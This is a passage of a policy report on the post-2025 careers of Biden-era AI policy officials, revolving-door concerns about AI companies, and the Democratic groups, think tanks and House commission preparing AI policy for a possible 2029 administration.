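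In October 2025 the institute published a report by Khan and colleagues on whether the United States should sell China the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newest generation at the time. A second report, on the older H100 and H200 chips, followed on 7 December. The next day Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The institute had let Khan publish detailed technical work while the decision was still open, which is about the most a think tank can offer, but the work doesn't seem to have had much effect on Trump.

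Alasdair Phillips-Robins advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on AI and export controls from 2023 to 2025, and continues to work on them at the Carnegie Endowment. In an AI Frontiers article, he argues that the government should worry less about keeping China's chips a generation behind and more about keeping America's total computing power ahead. He is one of two Raimondo advisers who are still studying the question they dealt with in office, at different think tanks. If either returns to the Commerce Department, he will have followed the question throughout his time out of government.

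Bruce Reed, who had worked on domestic policy for Bill Clinton, returned to an earlier employer, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families about media and technology. In *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), it announced his appointment ten weeks after the inauguration. He also leads its new Youth AI Safety Institute, whose funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as Tech Policy Press reported. Common Sense Media does criticise its funders' products, and has rated one of OpenAI's models "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". Reed's work now centres on children, a much narrower subject than he handled in the White House.

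### AI companies

Tarun Chhabra was a Pentagon speechwriter and a researcher at Brookings and CSET before he joined Biden's National Security Council. From 2021 to 2025 he led policy development on export controls and on investment to and from China, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* profile. He now works on many of the same questions at Anthropic and discusses them publicly as the company's representative, for instance in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

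In testimony for a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra said on Anthropic's behalf that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain America's lead in AI. The Washington Examiner obtained the text in advance and reported it in *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. The criticism is striking from someone who had led so much of that policy. He may well believe it, and former officials ought to be frank about what went wrong. But Anthropic has campaigned for tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't tell how much of the testimony was his own view.

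Elizabeth Kelly's move is more awkward. As the first director of the AI Safety Institute, she reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the government test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left in February 2025 and now runs Anthropic's work on socially useful applications of AI (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*). The institute had no power to regulate either company, and there is no evidence that she favoured Anthropic. But a future director who hopes to work for one of these companies might hesitate to publish bad test results for its models.

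Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally worked on. Senior officials must also wait before lobbying their old agency. Former officials can advise their new colleagues behind the scenes straight away. Trump promised in 2023 to ban federal workers from joining companies they had regulated, but Headley (2026), in *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets "revolving door" restrictions lapse*, found that he had not done so.

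### State government and Congress

Michael Boyce began his federal career as a refugee officer, deciding whether applicants could resettle in the United States, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). He later wrote policy on the government's use of generative AI at the White House budget office, and then founded Homeland Security's AI Corps. *Governor Moore Announces Senior AI Advisor for State of Maryland*, from the Maryland Governor's Office, calls this team of 50 experts the largest civilian AI team in the federal government.

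In June 2025 he joined U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helps state and local governments with technology, and a year later he took a job with Maryland's state government, according to StateScoop's *Maryland names former federal AI leader as state's responsible AI senior advisor*. He works there on public benefits, the state workforce and a laboratory where agencies can try out AI tools. He is getting practice in running things, which think tank fellows mostly don't get. But his work is about how governments should use AI, and little of it concerns pathogens, stolen model weights or chip exports to China.

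Oregon made a similar appointment, hiring former Biden White House aide Nik Blosser as AI strategist and chief privacy officer, StateScoop reported. He doesn't appear to have worked on AI policy under Biden.

None of the fourteen seems to have gone straight from the administration to a job in Congress. Nik Marda came closest. After the White House, he led technical work on AI governance at Mozilla, then managed a congressional campaign in southern Minnesota while teaching part-time, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Nik Marda* page. Roll Call (2025) found a handful of former Biden officials running for House seats, but those it described had worked on other subjects, such as small business. More former AI officials may take jobs in Congress once Democrats chair its committees.

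### What each kind of job preserves

The comparison below is a generalisation, and individual jobs differ.

| | University | Think tank | AI company | State government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased frontier models | Rare | Rare | Possible, depending on the job | Rare |
| Security clearance | Usually inactive, except at laboratories with classified work | Usually inactive | Can stay active for work on classified contracts | Usually inactive |
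| Freedom to publish | Widest | Wide | Limited by the company's interests | Limited by the governor's policies |
| Pay | Moderate | Moderate, but high for some leaders | Highest | Moderate |
| Acceptability as an appointee | Few objections | Depends on funders | Disputed | Few objections |

Access to models matters because companies test new systems for months before releasing them. A professor can study a released model, but the company's own staff can learn how it behaved before engineers added safeguards and which precautions were hard to apply. The company's policy staff won't all see these details, but they can ask a colleague.

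A security clearance depends on having a job that requires one. Officials lose access to classified information when they leave, and after about two years an agency may need to investigate them again before restoring it. Most of Biden's officials left in January 2025, and no Democratic president can take office before January 2029. Those who want to stay cleared need an employer with classified work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the Pentagon. Diane Staheli works there in cybersecurity, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Diane Staheli Bio* (2026).

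AI companies can offer classified work too. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But companies can fall out with the government, as Anthropic did over how the Pentagon could use its models. A president can also act against individuals, as Trump did in March 2025 when he ordered agencies to withdraw Jake Sullivan's access to classified information.

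The difference in pay is smaller for policy staff than for engineers. Anthropic's *Manager, National Security Policy* (2026), an advertisement for a job working alongside Chhabra, listed a salary of $295,000 to $345,000. The government's general pay scale stops just below $200,000, so the job paid about one and a half times as much as a senior federal post or slightly more. Some think tanks pay their leaders better than that, as the Center for Renewing America did with Russell Vought.

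It is hard to predict whether working at a company will hurt someone's chances of an appointment. Biden hired Brian Deese from BlackRock, and Trump took several of his AI advisers from technology companies and investors. But AI companies have since become a bigger political target, with critics in both parties. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in March 2026 that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over", according to the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026). He exaggerated, since many of the most senior staff had gone to universities, but a nominee from Anthropic can expect to hear the same charge at a Senate hearing.

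### Two counts with different starting points

Two organisations have tried to trace more of the former officials, and their results seem to disagree. Pirate Wires, a news outlet sympathetic to the technology industry, reviewed the careers of 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy, along with ten less partisan people from a Defense Department office. It found that most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies, though this depends on whom it counted as leading. Its article was scornful of Biden's caution about AI, but the outlet had no obvious reason to misreport where his staff had gone.

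The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, listed 98 former senior Biden officials who had joined AI companies or related firms by 3 August 2026 in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). It searched for people who had served in the executive branch under Biden and worked for such a firm or sat on its board. It judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

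The two counts are compatible because they cover different groups. Pirate Wires looked up the new employers of people who had worked on AI policy, while the Revolving Door Project started with employers and looked for senior officials, whether or not they had worked on AI. Even if all 35 former Biden staff in the Pirate Wires review had joined companies, they would make up little more than a third of the 98.

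In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, counted 22 former officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir, a data company that works for the Pentagon and immigration authorities. Those four companies employed 48, or about half, of the former officials it found in the AI industry, which it defined broadly to include chip makers, defence firms, lobbying groups, consultants with AI clients, and investors with prominent stakes in AI start-ups. One of the Meta employees, Steven Schram, had held various State Department posts and now manages a child safety project, so he probably wouldn't belong in a study of AI policymakers.

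That newsletter, published nine days after the tracker, put the total at "over 100". Beaty (2026) last updated the list in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* on 16 September, but the organisation doesn't seem to have published a newer exact figure.

The tracker can't show what share of Biden's senior officials these people represent. The researchers looked for officials at AI companies and had no reason to record those who became professors, retired or joined a hospital. They also gave no total for the senior officials who met their definition. Dividing 98 by the roughly 4,000 appointed posts gives about 2.5 per cent, and by the 1,300 that need a Senate vote, 7.5 per cent. Neither is a reliable estimate, because the list can include senior career officials and several people may have held the same post over four years.

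### Are the companies buying influence?

The Revolving Door Project thinks that AI companies hire former Biden officials partly to gain influence with the next Democratic administration. The former officials know how agencies award contracts and write rules, and some will probably return to government with friends at their old company. The group thinks a Democratic president should keep them out of senior jobs, especially in AI policy and government purchasing.

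Many of the former officials who joined AI companies work with the government or on policy. At OpenAI, Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official, heads national security partnerships with the government, and Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, works on national security policy. Two others came from the office that distributed federal money for chip factories. At Anthropic, Joel Meyer, who set up Homeland Security's first AI task force, deals with civilian agencies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI also spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $3.53 million, not counting payments to outside firms.

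The AI companies also court Republicans. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Dean Ball had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures by August 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). A month later, OpenAI hired three more people, with ties to both parties, to work on state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). This suggests that the companies want good relations with whichever party governs. People who fear that the companies plan to capture the Democrats would worry about this too, though it is a weaker charge.

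Those who defend appointing people from AI companies reply that most knowledge of advanced AI is now inside those companies. The newsletter AI for Gods, which is not an authoritative source, says that anyone who understands AI at the highest level has probably worked with a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers train the models, see their failures first and decide what to tell outsiders. The AI Safety Institute could test unreleased models only because the companies agreed to it. If a Democratic president refused to appoint anyone from industry, the new officials might spend their first months learning what company engineers already know.

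This is a good argument for hiring researchers and security engineers, but it is less persuasive for the people the watchdog names, whose jobs mostly involve policy, partnerships and sales to government. Someone who spends three years selling AI to federal agencies will learn a lot about what agencies buy, but perhaps not much about testing models for dangerous abilities. The same newsletter also raises doubts about whether such an appointee would be "shaping policy, or protecting their former ecosystem".

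The watchdog has shown that the companies hired these people and lobby heavily, but it hasn't identified a decision that any of the hires changed. Any favours from a future Democratic administration are at least two years away. Conflict-of-interest rules on shareholdings will help somewhat, but they can't do much about friendships, or about habits of thought picked up at work.

### The career staff

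Biden's White House had also tried to build AI expertise among permanent employees. In mid-2024 it said that federal agencies were hiring hundreds of AI professionals and that thousands of people had applied (The White House, 2024). Many of the new employees were still on probation or had fixed-term contracts when Trump took office, so his administration could dismiss them with little process.

Within months, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed hundreds of recent technology hires in broader cuts to probationary and fixed-term staff, according to TechStory. More left when Musk's team took over the U.S. Digital Service, a group of technologists in the White House, and closed a technology office at the General Services Administration. Agencies later looked for people with the same skills. TechStory relied on others' reporting and gave no exact total, but its account fits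 the timing of the hiring drive.

The federal AI testing institute became CAISI in June 2025, four months after Kelly left, according to the machine-written Longterm Wiki. There seems to be no public count of how many of its career scientists and engineers resigned or lost their jobs. This is a serious gap because they had tested unreleased models for the government, and almost nobody outside the AI companies has that experience.

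Export control work suffered as well. The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, many of them anonymously, and reported that cuts at the National Security Council had left the government without much of its technical expertise. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Former officials may have overstated the loss, since they have reason to think well of their own work. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that the national cyber director's head of policy also planned to leave.

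Some career staff now work on subjects close to their old ones. Joe Khawam spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer, advising on matters including sanctions and export controls, and now directs legal and AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, according to Just Security's *Joe Khawam* page. Others joined AI companies. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that some of the senior civil servants on its list may have planned to stay in government before the administration pushed them out.

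Career specialists who lost their jobs are harder to bring back than the appointees. A Democratic president could give Buchanan or Khan a White House job on the first day, but career specialists generally have to compete for positions, and those who have settled elsewhere may not want to risk a second dismissal. New groups such as the American Innovation Policy Forum, described in Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026), have former senior officials as advisers, but an engineer who tested models for a year before losing the job is unlikely to be on anyone's list of candidates.

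## Who is preparing AI policy for the next Democratic administration?

Several groups hope to shape what a Democratic president would do about AI in January 2029, but none seems to have published a full programme yet. Three launched or announced new AI work in the second half of 2026. They are mostly studying voters, building coalitions or preparing to brief lawmakers. The Center for American Progress (CAP) and other older think tanks write more about policy itself, and a commission of House Democrats has promised a framework by the end of the year. Some Democrats want to stop work on the most advanced systems, while others want the country to build and use AI faster.

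A party preparing for office needs message research to learn what voters think about AI and which arguments persuade them. It also needs policy drafts that turn an aim, such as safer models, into rules an agency could apply, with definitions, deadlines and penalties. And it has to keep specialists it could appoint, which usually means somebody pays them to stay in the field. Candidates will want the message research in 2027 and 2028, but a new administration will depend much more on the drafts and the specialists.

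### The groups that announced AI work in 2026

Alex Roark, who worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Joe Biden, launched the American Innovation Policy Forum in July 2026 with other alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations. They want to define a centre-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Axios reported that the forum would hold listening sessions around the country and base its recommendations on them. Its fellows would start briefing lawmakers in the autumn, with advice from a council of former senior officials.

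Roark's example of what can go wrong was a very large data centre in Utah. Its backers proposed it in the same month that the governor asked residents to save water, and later scaled it back. That dispute is about local resources, and the forum's launch plans didn't mention testing dangerous models or protecting them from theft. Roark does want the forum to cover AI regulation in general and to propose a national framework. He expected to name the fellows within weeks, but by early December neither their names nor the forum's budget seemed to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the forum pays anyone to work on AI full time.

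Alex Bores, a former Palantir engineer and a New York state assemblyman, has raised more money for a different plan. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for developers of the most capable AI models. In September 2026, after losing a congressional primary in which AI interests spent heavily on both sides, he launched a non-profit called Who Decides with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the group had already raised $10 million and hoped to raise $20 million more in 2027. CAP's budget in 2004, its first full year, was also $10 million, though a dollar bought more then.

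Bores wants to bring together organisations that Democrats already trust, rather than write a programme and hand it to the party. He wants to help each one develop its own AI agenda and find "a shared floor" that all of them can support. Who Decides will work through groups already active in 11 battleground states. He used a similar method for the RAISE Act, which 55 organisations backed for reasons ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools.

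Every group has to accept a shared set of minimum policies. A union that fears layoffs and a biosecurity group that fears engineered pathogens may agree on little beyond making companies disclose more. Still, Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that another 16 members of Congress did so in the week after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about AI. These are his own figures, and everyone who contacted him was a Democrat.

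Tomorrow Together, which the AP has also called Together Tomorrow, comes from campaign politics and spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more AI regulation. Ten days after the vote, it announced an initial $1.1 million research effort into how Democrats should talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of 2028* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its co-founders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy in Biden's White House.

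The group supports new limits on AI and on data centres. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, thinks there could be "more and worse AI incidents" within a year and wants to be ready to respond. But the group's research is about persuasion, so a candidate could use it to decide how to describe a safety rule, but an official would still need someone else to write the rule.

Message research can also pull a party towards the parts of AI policy that are easiest to campaign on. Attacks on data centres helped the Democrats who won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). The following August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) judged that AI was still not a top issue for most voters except where they linked data centres to electricity costs. Support for regulation in general is broad. In an Annenberg Public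 Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 per cent of Republicans. (Bores puts support for more regulation at 80 per cent.)

Few of those people have a view on which models the government should test or what should happen when one fails. Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society told Hendrix after the midterms that it would be tricky to turn a protest vote against AI and data centres into a governing agenda. He expected progressives, centrists and conservatives to present quite different policies as standing up to the technology companies.

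### What the older organisations have published

The Center for American Progress (CAP) covers the widest range of AI subjects. Its publication list, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes work from 2025 and 2026 on privacy law, union bargaining, personalised pricing, military AI and the national debt. Adam Conner, who leads its technology policy team, wrote much of the material on frontier models. In August 2026 he argued that the Trump administration's new framework for those models was voluntary in name only and amounted to a licensing system. In September he and Nicole Alvarez attacked the SANDBOX Act, a Republican bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

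Conner and two foreign policy colleagues also proposed, in a paper about China, that the American and Chinese governments use a dialogue planned for September to define urgent safety concerns, share research and explore the "pacing" of the most advanced work. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, two CAP writers concluded that Trump had failed to win anything meaningful on AI. In October Allison McManus urged Congress to put safeguards on military AI into the annual defence bill. Doing policy work on short deadlines, as Heritage did in the 1980s, keeps CAP's staff familiar with the details.

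By November, the Center for American Progress (CAP) was treating the danger from automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as an emergency. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) called for a temporary committee of members from both chambers to deal with it. A joint committee would have a clear advantage because AI falls under many permanent committees, including those for commerce, defence and intelligence, and none of them covers all of it.

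Zoë Baird, who advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo under Biden and has written for CAP about pricing, proposed a different body in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026): a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government. She modeled it on the commissions that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War and investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. She also wanted some steps taken immediately, such as requiring embedded independent reviewers.

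Both proposals would create a body to work out what to do. This approach is sensible when experts disagree, and Baird argued that Congress was unprepared to legislate. It also suggests that two years before the next presidential election, people close to the party's main think tank had not fully worked out how to address the risk they considered most urgent.

Third Way, a centrist think tank, was more worried about losing the benefits of AI. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a memo from about mid-2025, Sexton called deliberately slowing AI "a fool's errand" because China would carry on. He wanted more energy and federal land for data centres, more research funding and easier visas for foreign specialists. He opposed licensing AI developers because he thought it would protect established companies from newcomers.

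Sexton accepted that hostile states and terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe, and that a rogue AI could itself be a security threat. But he preferred to strengthen the government's defences rather than restrict developers. He wanted to restore the jobs that the Trump administration had cut at the federal cybersecurity agency. He also wanted that agency, the FBI and NIST to get more resources and to work with companies on preventing espionage and checking that models act in human interests. The memo is useful as a statement of priorities, but a new appointee would still have to decide who does the checking and what a company must do if its model fails.

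The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator approaches AI mainly through competition and finance. Its director, Ganesh Sitaraman, is a long-time adviser to Elizabeth Warren. Asad Ramzanali, who runs its AI work, has written about surveillance and a possible AI bubble. The progressive Roosevelt Institute has similar interests. In October 2026 the Roosevelt Institute (2026) and Data & Society announced three residents who will work on steering generative AI investment and policy towards the public interest. Neither the accelerator nor the Roosevelt Institute has made model testing or weight security a main focus.

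Americans for Responsible Innovation has, but it is bipartisan. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and under secretary of the Army, started it in 2024 with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, using their own money. Carson later co-founded Public First with AFPI's Chris Stewart. According to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI*, the group's first proposals borrowed from rules that already worked in other industries:

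- An oversight board would check the quality of outside AI audits, as a similar board does for company accountants.
- Cloud companies would have to know who was using their computers to train AI models, as banks must know their customers.
- Democracies would coordinate on the AI supply chain through a group modelled on the one for nuclear suppliers.
- Developers would report failures to shared databases, as in cybersecurity.

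These ideas are closer to AI risk expertise than most of what the aligned groups have produced since. The group's first liaison to Congress had worked for two Democratic senators, Joe Manchin and Amy Klobuchar. But Republicans and libertarians sit on its board, and a Republican president could use the same proposals. In 2026 the group also joined the fight over state laws, described below.

Raimondo has taken a bipartisan route, chairing the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce with Paul Ryan, the former Republican House speaker. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute host the commission, which plans to spend a year writing policy playbooks for several possible futures, in time to influence presidential platforms. It focuses on jobs, so it won't use much of what Raimondo learned about chip exports and model testing at the Commerce Department.

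### Who keeps people the party could appoint

The table compares the main groups. "Not public" means that no figure for AI work seems to be available.

| Group | Money for AI work | Main work | View of AI risk | Does it keep possible appointees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovation Policy Forum | Not public | Listening sessions, then policy drafting | Wants a national framework, with no detailed position on severe risk at its launch | Plans to, through fellowships |
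| Who Decides | $10 million raised, $30 million planned | Coalition building and message | Founder wrote a safety law for frontier models | No programme announced |
| Tomorrow Together | $1.1 million for research, after $6.5 million on the midterms | Message research | Wants limits on AI and data centres | No programme announced |
| Center for American Progress | Not public | Policy drafting | Considers automated AI research an urgent danger | Yes |
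| Third Way | Not public | Policy drafting | Takes severe risk seriously but opposes slowing AI | Yes |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Not public | Policy drafting | Concentrates on market power and finance | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Founders' seed money in 2024 | Policy drafting and lobbying | Wants audits, incident reports and controls on computing power | Yes, for either party |

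A "yes" in the last column means only that the group employs people with relevant experience. At CAP, for example, Jared Bernstein, who chaired Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, has written about AI and the national debt and about companies' use of personal data to set prices. He would be a strong candidate for an economic post in any Democratic administration, but not for the job of running CAISI.

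Few of the people who could run AI policy in the next Democratic administration, or write its chip export rules, work for groups aligned with the party. Saif Khan and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, for example, work at think tanks outside the party's network, and others work at universities and AI companies. The party doesn't have to pay them and can still hire them later, but it has no say in what they work on, and they have no obligation to wait until it returns to power.

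Newcomers also tend to learn the subject in non-partisan programmes. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, introduced a group of AI safety policy fellows in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*. Their projects include better ways for the government to evaluate frontier models, stronger protection against biological threats, and training an AI safety workforce. A new administration would want expertise in these areas, and no aligned group has announced a comparable programme.

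Democrats don't appear to have a public counterpart to Project 2025's personnel database that covers AI. Someone may be keeping a private list. After the backlash against Heritage over Project 2025 in 2024, Democrats have good reason not to advertise one, and a list of AI specialists could be short enough for a few former officials to keep in a spreadsheet. But a private list would favour people its keepers already know, whereas Project 2025 took applications from the public.

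It is also early in the election cycle. Heritage published its policy book about 19 months before the 2024 election, and the equivalent date for Democrats is April 2027. At this stage of the last cycle, AFPI had already published its policy book, but neither AFPI nor Heritage had an AI team.

### How far should the government go?

The groups are preparing for a president whose AI policy nobody can yet predict. Democrats disagree mainly about how soon severe dangers from AI will arrive, whether American restraint would simply help China, and how much freedom states should have to set their own AI policy.

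Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 with Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems. That November, the libertarian magazine Reason reported in a critical article that Casar's priority for the new Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

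The case for a pause is that if AI systems begin to improve their successors quickly, officials may have no time to design tests for one generation before the next arrives. Sexton objects that China would overtake the United States in the meantime. Sanders's proposals address this by including cooperation with China on AI safety, along with a moratorium on data centres (Axios, 2026). Cooperation would require Beijing's agreement and a way for each country to check what the other was doing. The plan in CAP's paper on pacing the frontier also depended on talks with Beijing, although CAP has not endorsed Casar's bill.

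Supporters of laws like New York's RAISE Act would let development continue under supervision. The act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. This gives officials information they would otherwise have to ask companies to volunteer, and it doesn't depend on China. Those who favour a pause can reply that a published plan doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Companies object more to the prospect of different rules in every state.

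A third group of Democrats wants a national framework. In July 2025 the New Democrat Coalition, a large group of centre-left House members, published a platform called "An Innovation Agenda". According to Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025), the coalition shared the Republicans' emphasis on innovation but claimed to put middle-class workers at the centre. The coalition recognised that the party had lost valuable allies in Silicon Valley. Two months later Senator Mark Kelly proposed an AI Horizon Fund that technology companies would pay for, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025).

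In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write a national AI framework with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Their draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years. The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed that part, as Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported. These critics thought a national standard was worth having only if it was at least as strong as the state laws it replaced. Trahan thought that the threats were growing too fast to wait and that her draft met them "without smothering American innovation". Republican leaders did not fully support the draft either.

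Fewer elected Democrats defend the lightest approach to regulating AI than did a few years ago. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Daniel Castro hoped that pragmatic members of both parties would concentrate on American leadership and faster adoption, and feared that progressives and populist Republicans would ally against the large technology companies. His argument is worth considering for anyone who thinks AI will improve medicine or schools, because delaying those improvements harms people too. But two days after the midterms, even the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left coalition that technology companies fund, was calling on the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

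Some of the most prominent proposals are mainly about who profits from AI. Warren, who has been writing much of the party's 2028 playbook, proposed taxes on AI companies and data centres, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). Sanders wants a public fund to own half of each major AI company, with board seats and enough votes to block harmful decisions. Trump was also interested in public stakes, though he talked about sharing the money rather than about having control.

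The party will need different specialists depending on which policy it chooses. A pause would require inspectors who can tell whether a company is training a banned system, and diplomats who can negotiate with China. Safety rules would require model testers and lawyers, and a public fund would require people who understand corporate finance. None of the aligned groups is large enough to employ all these specialists, so each would have to guess which wing of the party will win the nomination in 2028.

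### The House Democrats' commission

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on 9 December 2025. Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee lead it. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone joined because they are the senior Democrats on the science committee and the energy and commerce committee, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). In the announcement, published by Lofgren's office as *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation*, Lieu promised support for innovation and "sensible guardrails" against significant harm. He criticised Trump for selling advanced chips to China.

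The commission spent much of its first year consulting. In March 2026 the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of members close to unions, wrote to press its views on the coming framework. In May the three leaders spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area with academics, students, labour experts and others, and visited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area*, 2026).

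The commission's clearest decision so far was to reject Trahan's draft on the day she released it. It thought the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Lieu then told Roll Call that the commission spoke only for itself. He also said it would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, for use when Democrats controlled the House. No framework seems to have appeared by early December. Neither the House caucus nor the party's presidential candidate will have to follow the framework.

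Critics on the left have distrusted the commission from the start. On the day it was announced, Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) reported that Gottheimer held stock worth up to tens of millions of dollars in companies that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. (Members of Congress disclose their holdings in broad ranges, so the exact figure is not public.) In a January letter, 11 advocacy groups, including the Revolving Door Project (2026), asked Jeffries to add members with stronger records on consumers and workers. They accused Lofgren and Lieu of siding with industry lobbyists against important bills on technology companies.

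The investigative newsroom The Lever then looked at campaign finance records. In *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, Goldstein (2026) found that the commission's five members had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors in the 2026 election cycle. Goldstein thought the donors seemed to want influence over the party's AI policy, particularly if it won the House. A few days earlier, Jeffries had told ABC that the commission would "present an aggressive framework" so that Congress could act.

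Lieu and Foushee had responded to the January letter. Lieu told Axios that the commission's purpose was to get a federal standard through Congress, and asked companies whether they would rather have rules from 17 states. Foushee pointed to her work on civil rights and competition, and said she wanted every American to share in the benefits of AI. Neither directly answered the point about money.

The donations are a fair reason to look closely at what the commission produces, but they don't show which way it will lean. Donors with links to AI want different things, and they spent on both sides of Bores's primary. In its one public test so far, the commission opposed a draft that would have suspended state laws, a goal the largest technology companies had pursued for a year. Lieu's remark about 17 states suggests he might accept the same bargain on better terms. The framework should make that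 clearer, because it will have to specify whether state laws survive and what companies must do in return if they don't.

### Jobs with official powers

A think tank fellow can recommend a rule but can't apply it and never has to answer for the result. State governments and Congress offer jobs with both responsibilities.

Most state AI jobs, like Michael Boyce's in Maryland, are about how agencies should use the technology. The RAISE Act, by contrast, sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest AI developers. Its staff will read safety plans, receive incident reports and decide when to question a company. A few years there would be very good preparation for a federal job in AI safety, if the law survives. Congress could override it, and Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws also threatens it.

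Congressional committees will have more jobs for Democrats from January 2027. By custom, the House majority gets about two thirds of the money for committee staff, so Democrats will have roughly twice as much as they do now. Committee staff draft bills, prepare subpoenas and question witnesses. Some also hold security clearances, so these jobs would help former officials whose clearances are about to lapse.

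The commission's two senior committee members, Lofgren and Pallone, are also in line to chair their committees. As chair, Lofgren would oversee NIST, and therefore CAISI, while Pallone's committee would handle most bills on consumer technology. Specialists who help them investigate how CAISI has changed since 2025 would learn what a new administration would have to rebuild.

Many in the party also want laws. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats, about half of those then serving, asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). House Democrats have since nominated Jeffries for speaker, and he will soon be able to schedule such votes himself. Hearings will be easier to arrange than laws will be to pass, because they don't need 60 votes in the Senate or Trump's signature.

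One odd episode suggests that some people near the leadership had noticed this. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a member of Jeffries' staff used an AI model to build a program that analysed lawmakers' social media posts. In September, the program generated a memo recommending hearings on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries' office said it had not known about the program and had never used its material, so the memo does not indicate what he will do.

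Committee jobs won't suit all the policy experts waiting for the next administration. Each field has few of these jobs, and chairs often hire people who have worked in Congress before. Someone who spends two years writing a bill on model testing will also learn which senators object to it and why, but won't gain experience running a laboratory, hiring engineers or negotiating with a company for access to an unreleased model.

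## Who pays for this work, and does the money shape the advice?

Foundations, wealthy individuals and companies pay for most of the groups that employ AI policy experts outside government. The best-documented funder of AI risk expertise is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its grants influenced which subjects think tanks studied and who got a start in the field. There seems to be no public evidence that a donor got an expert to change a recommendation, but some groups disclose so little that outsiders would struggle to find out.

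### One foundation and one research centre

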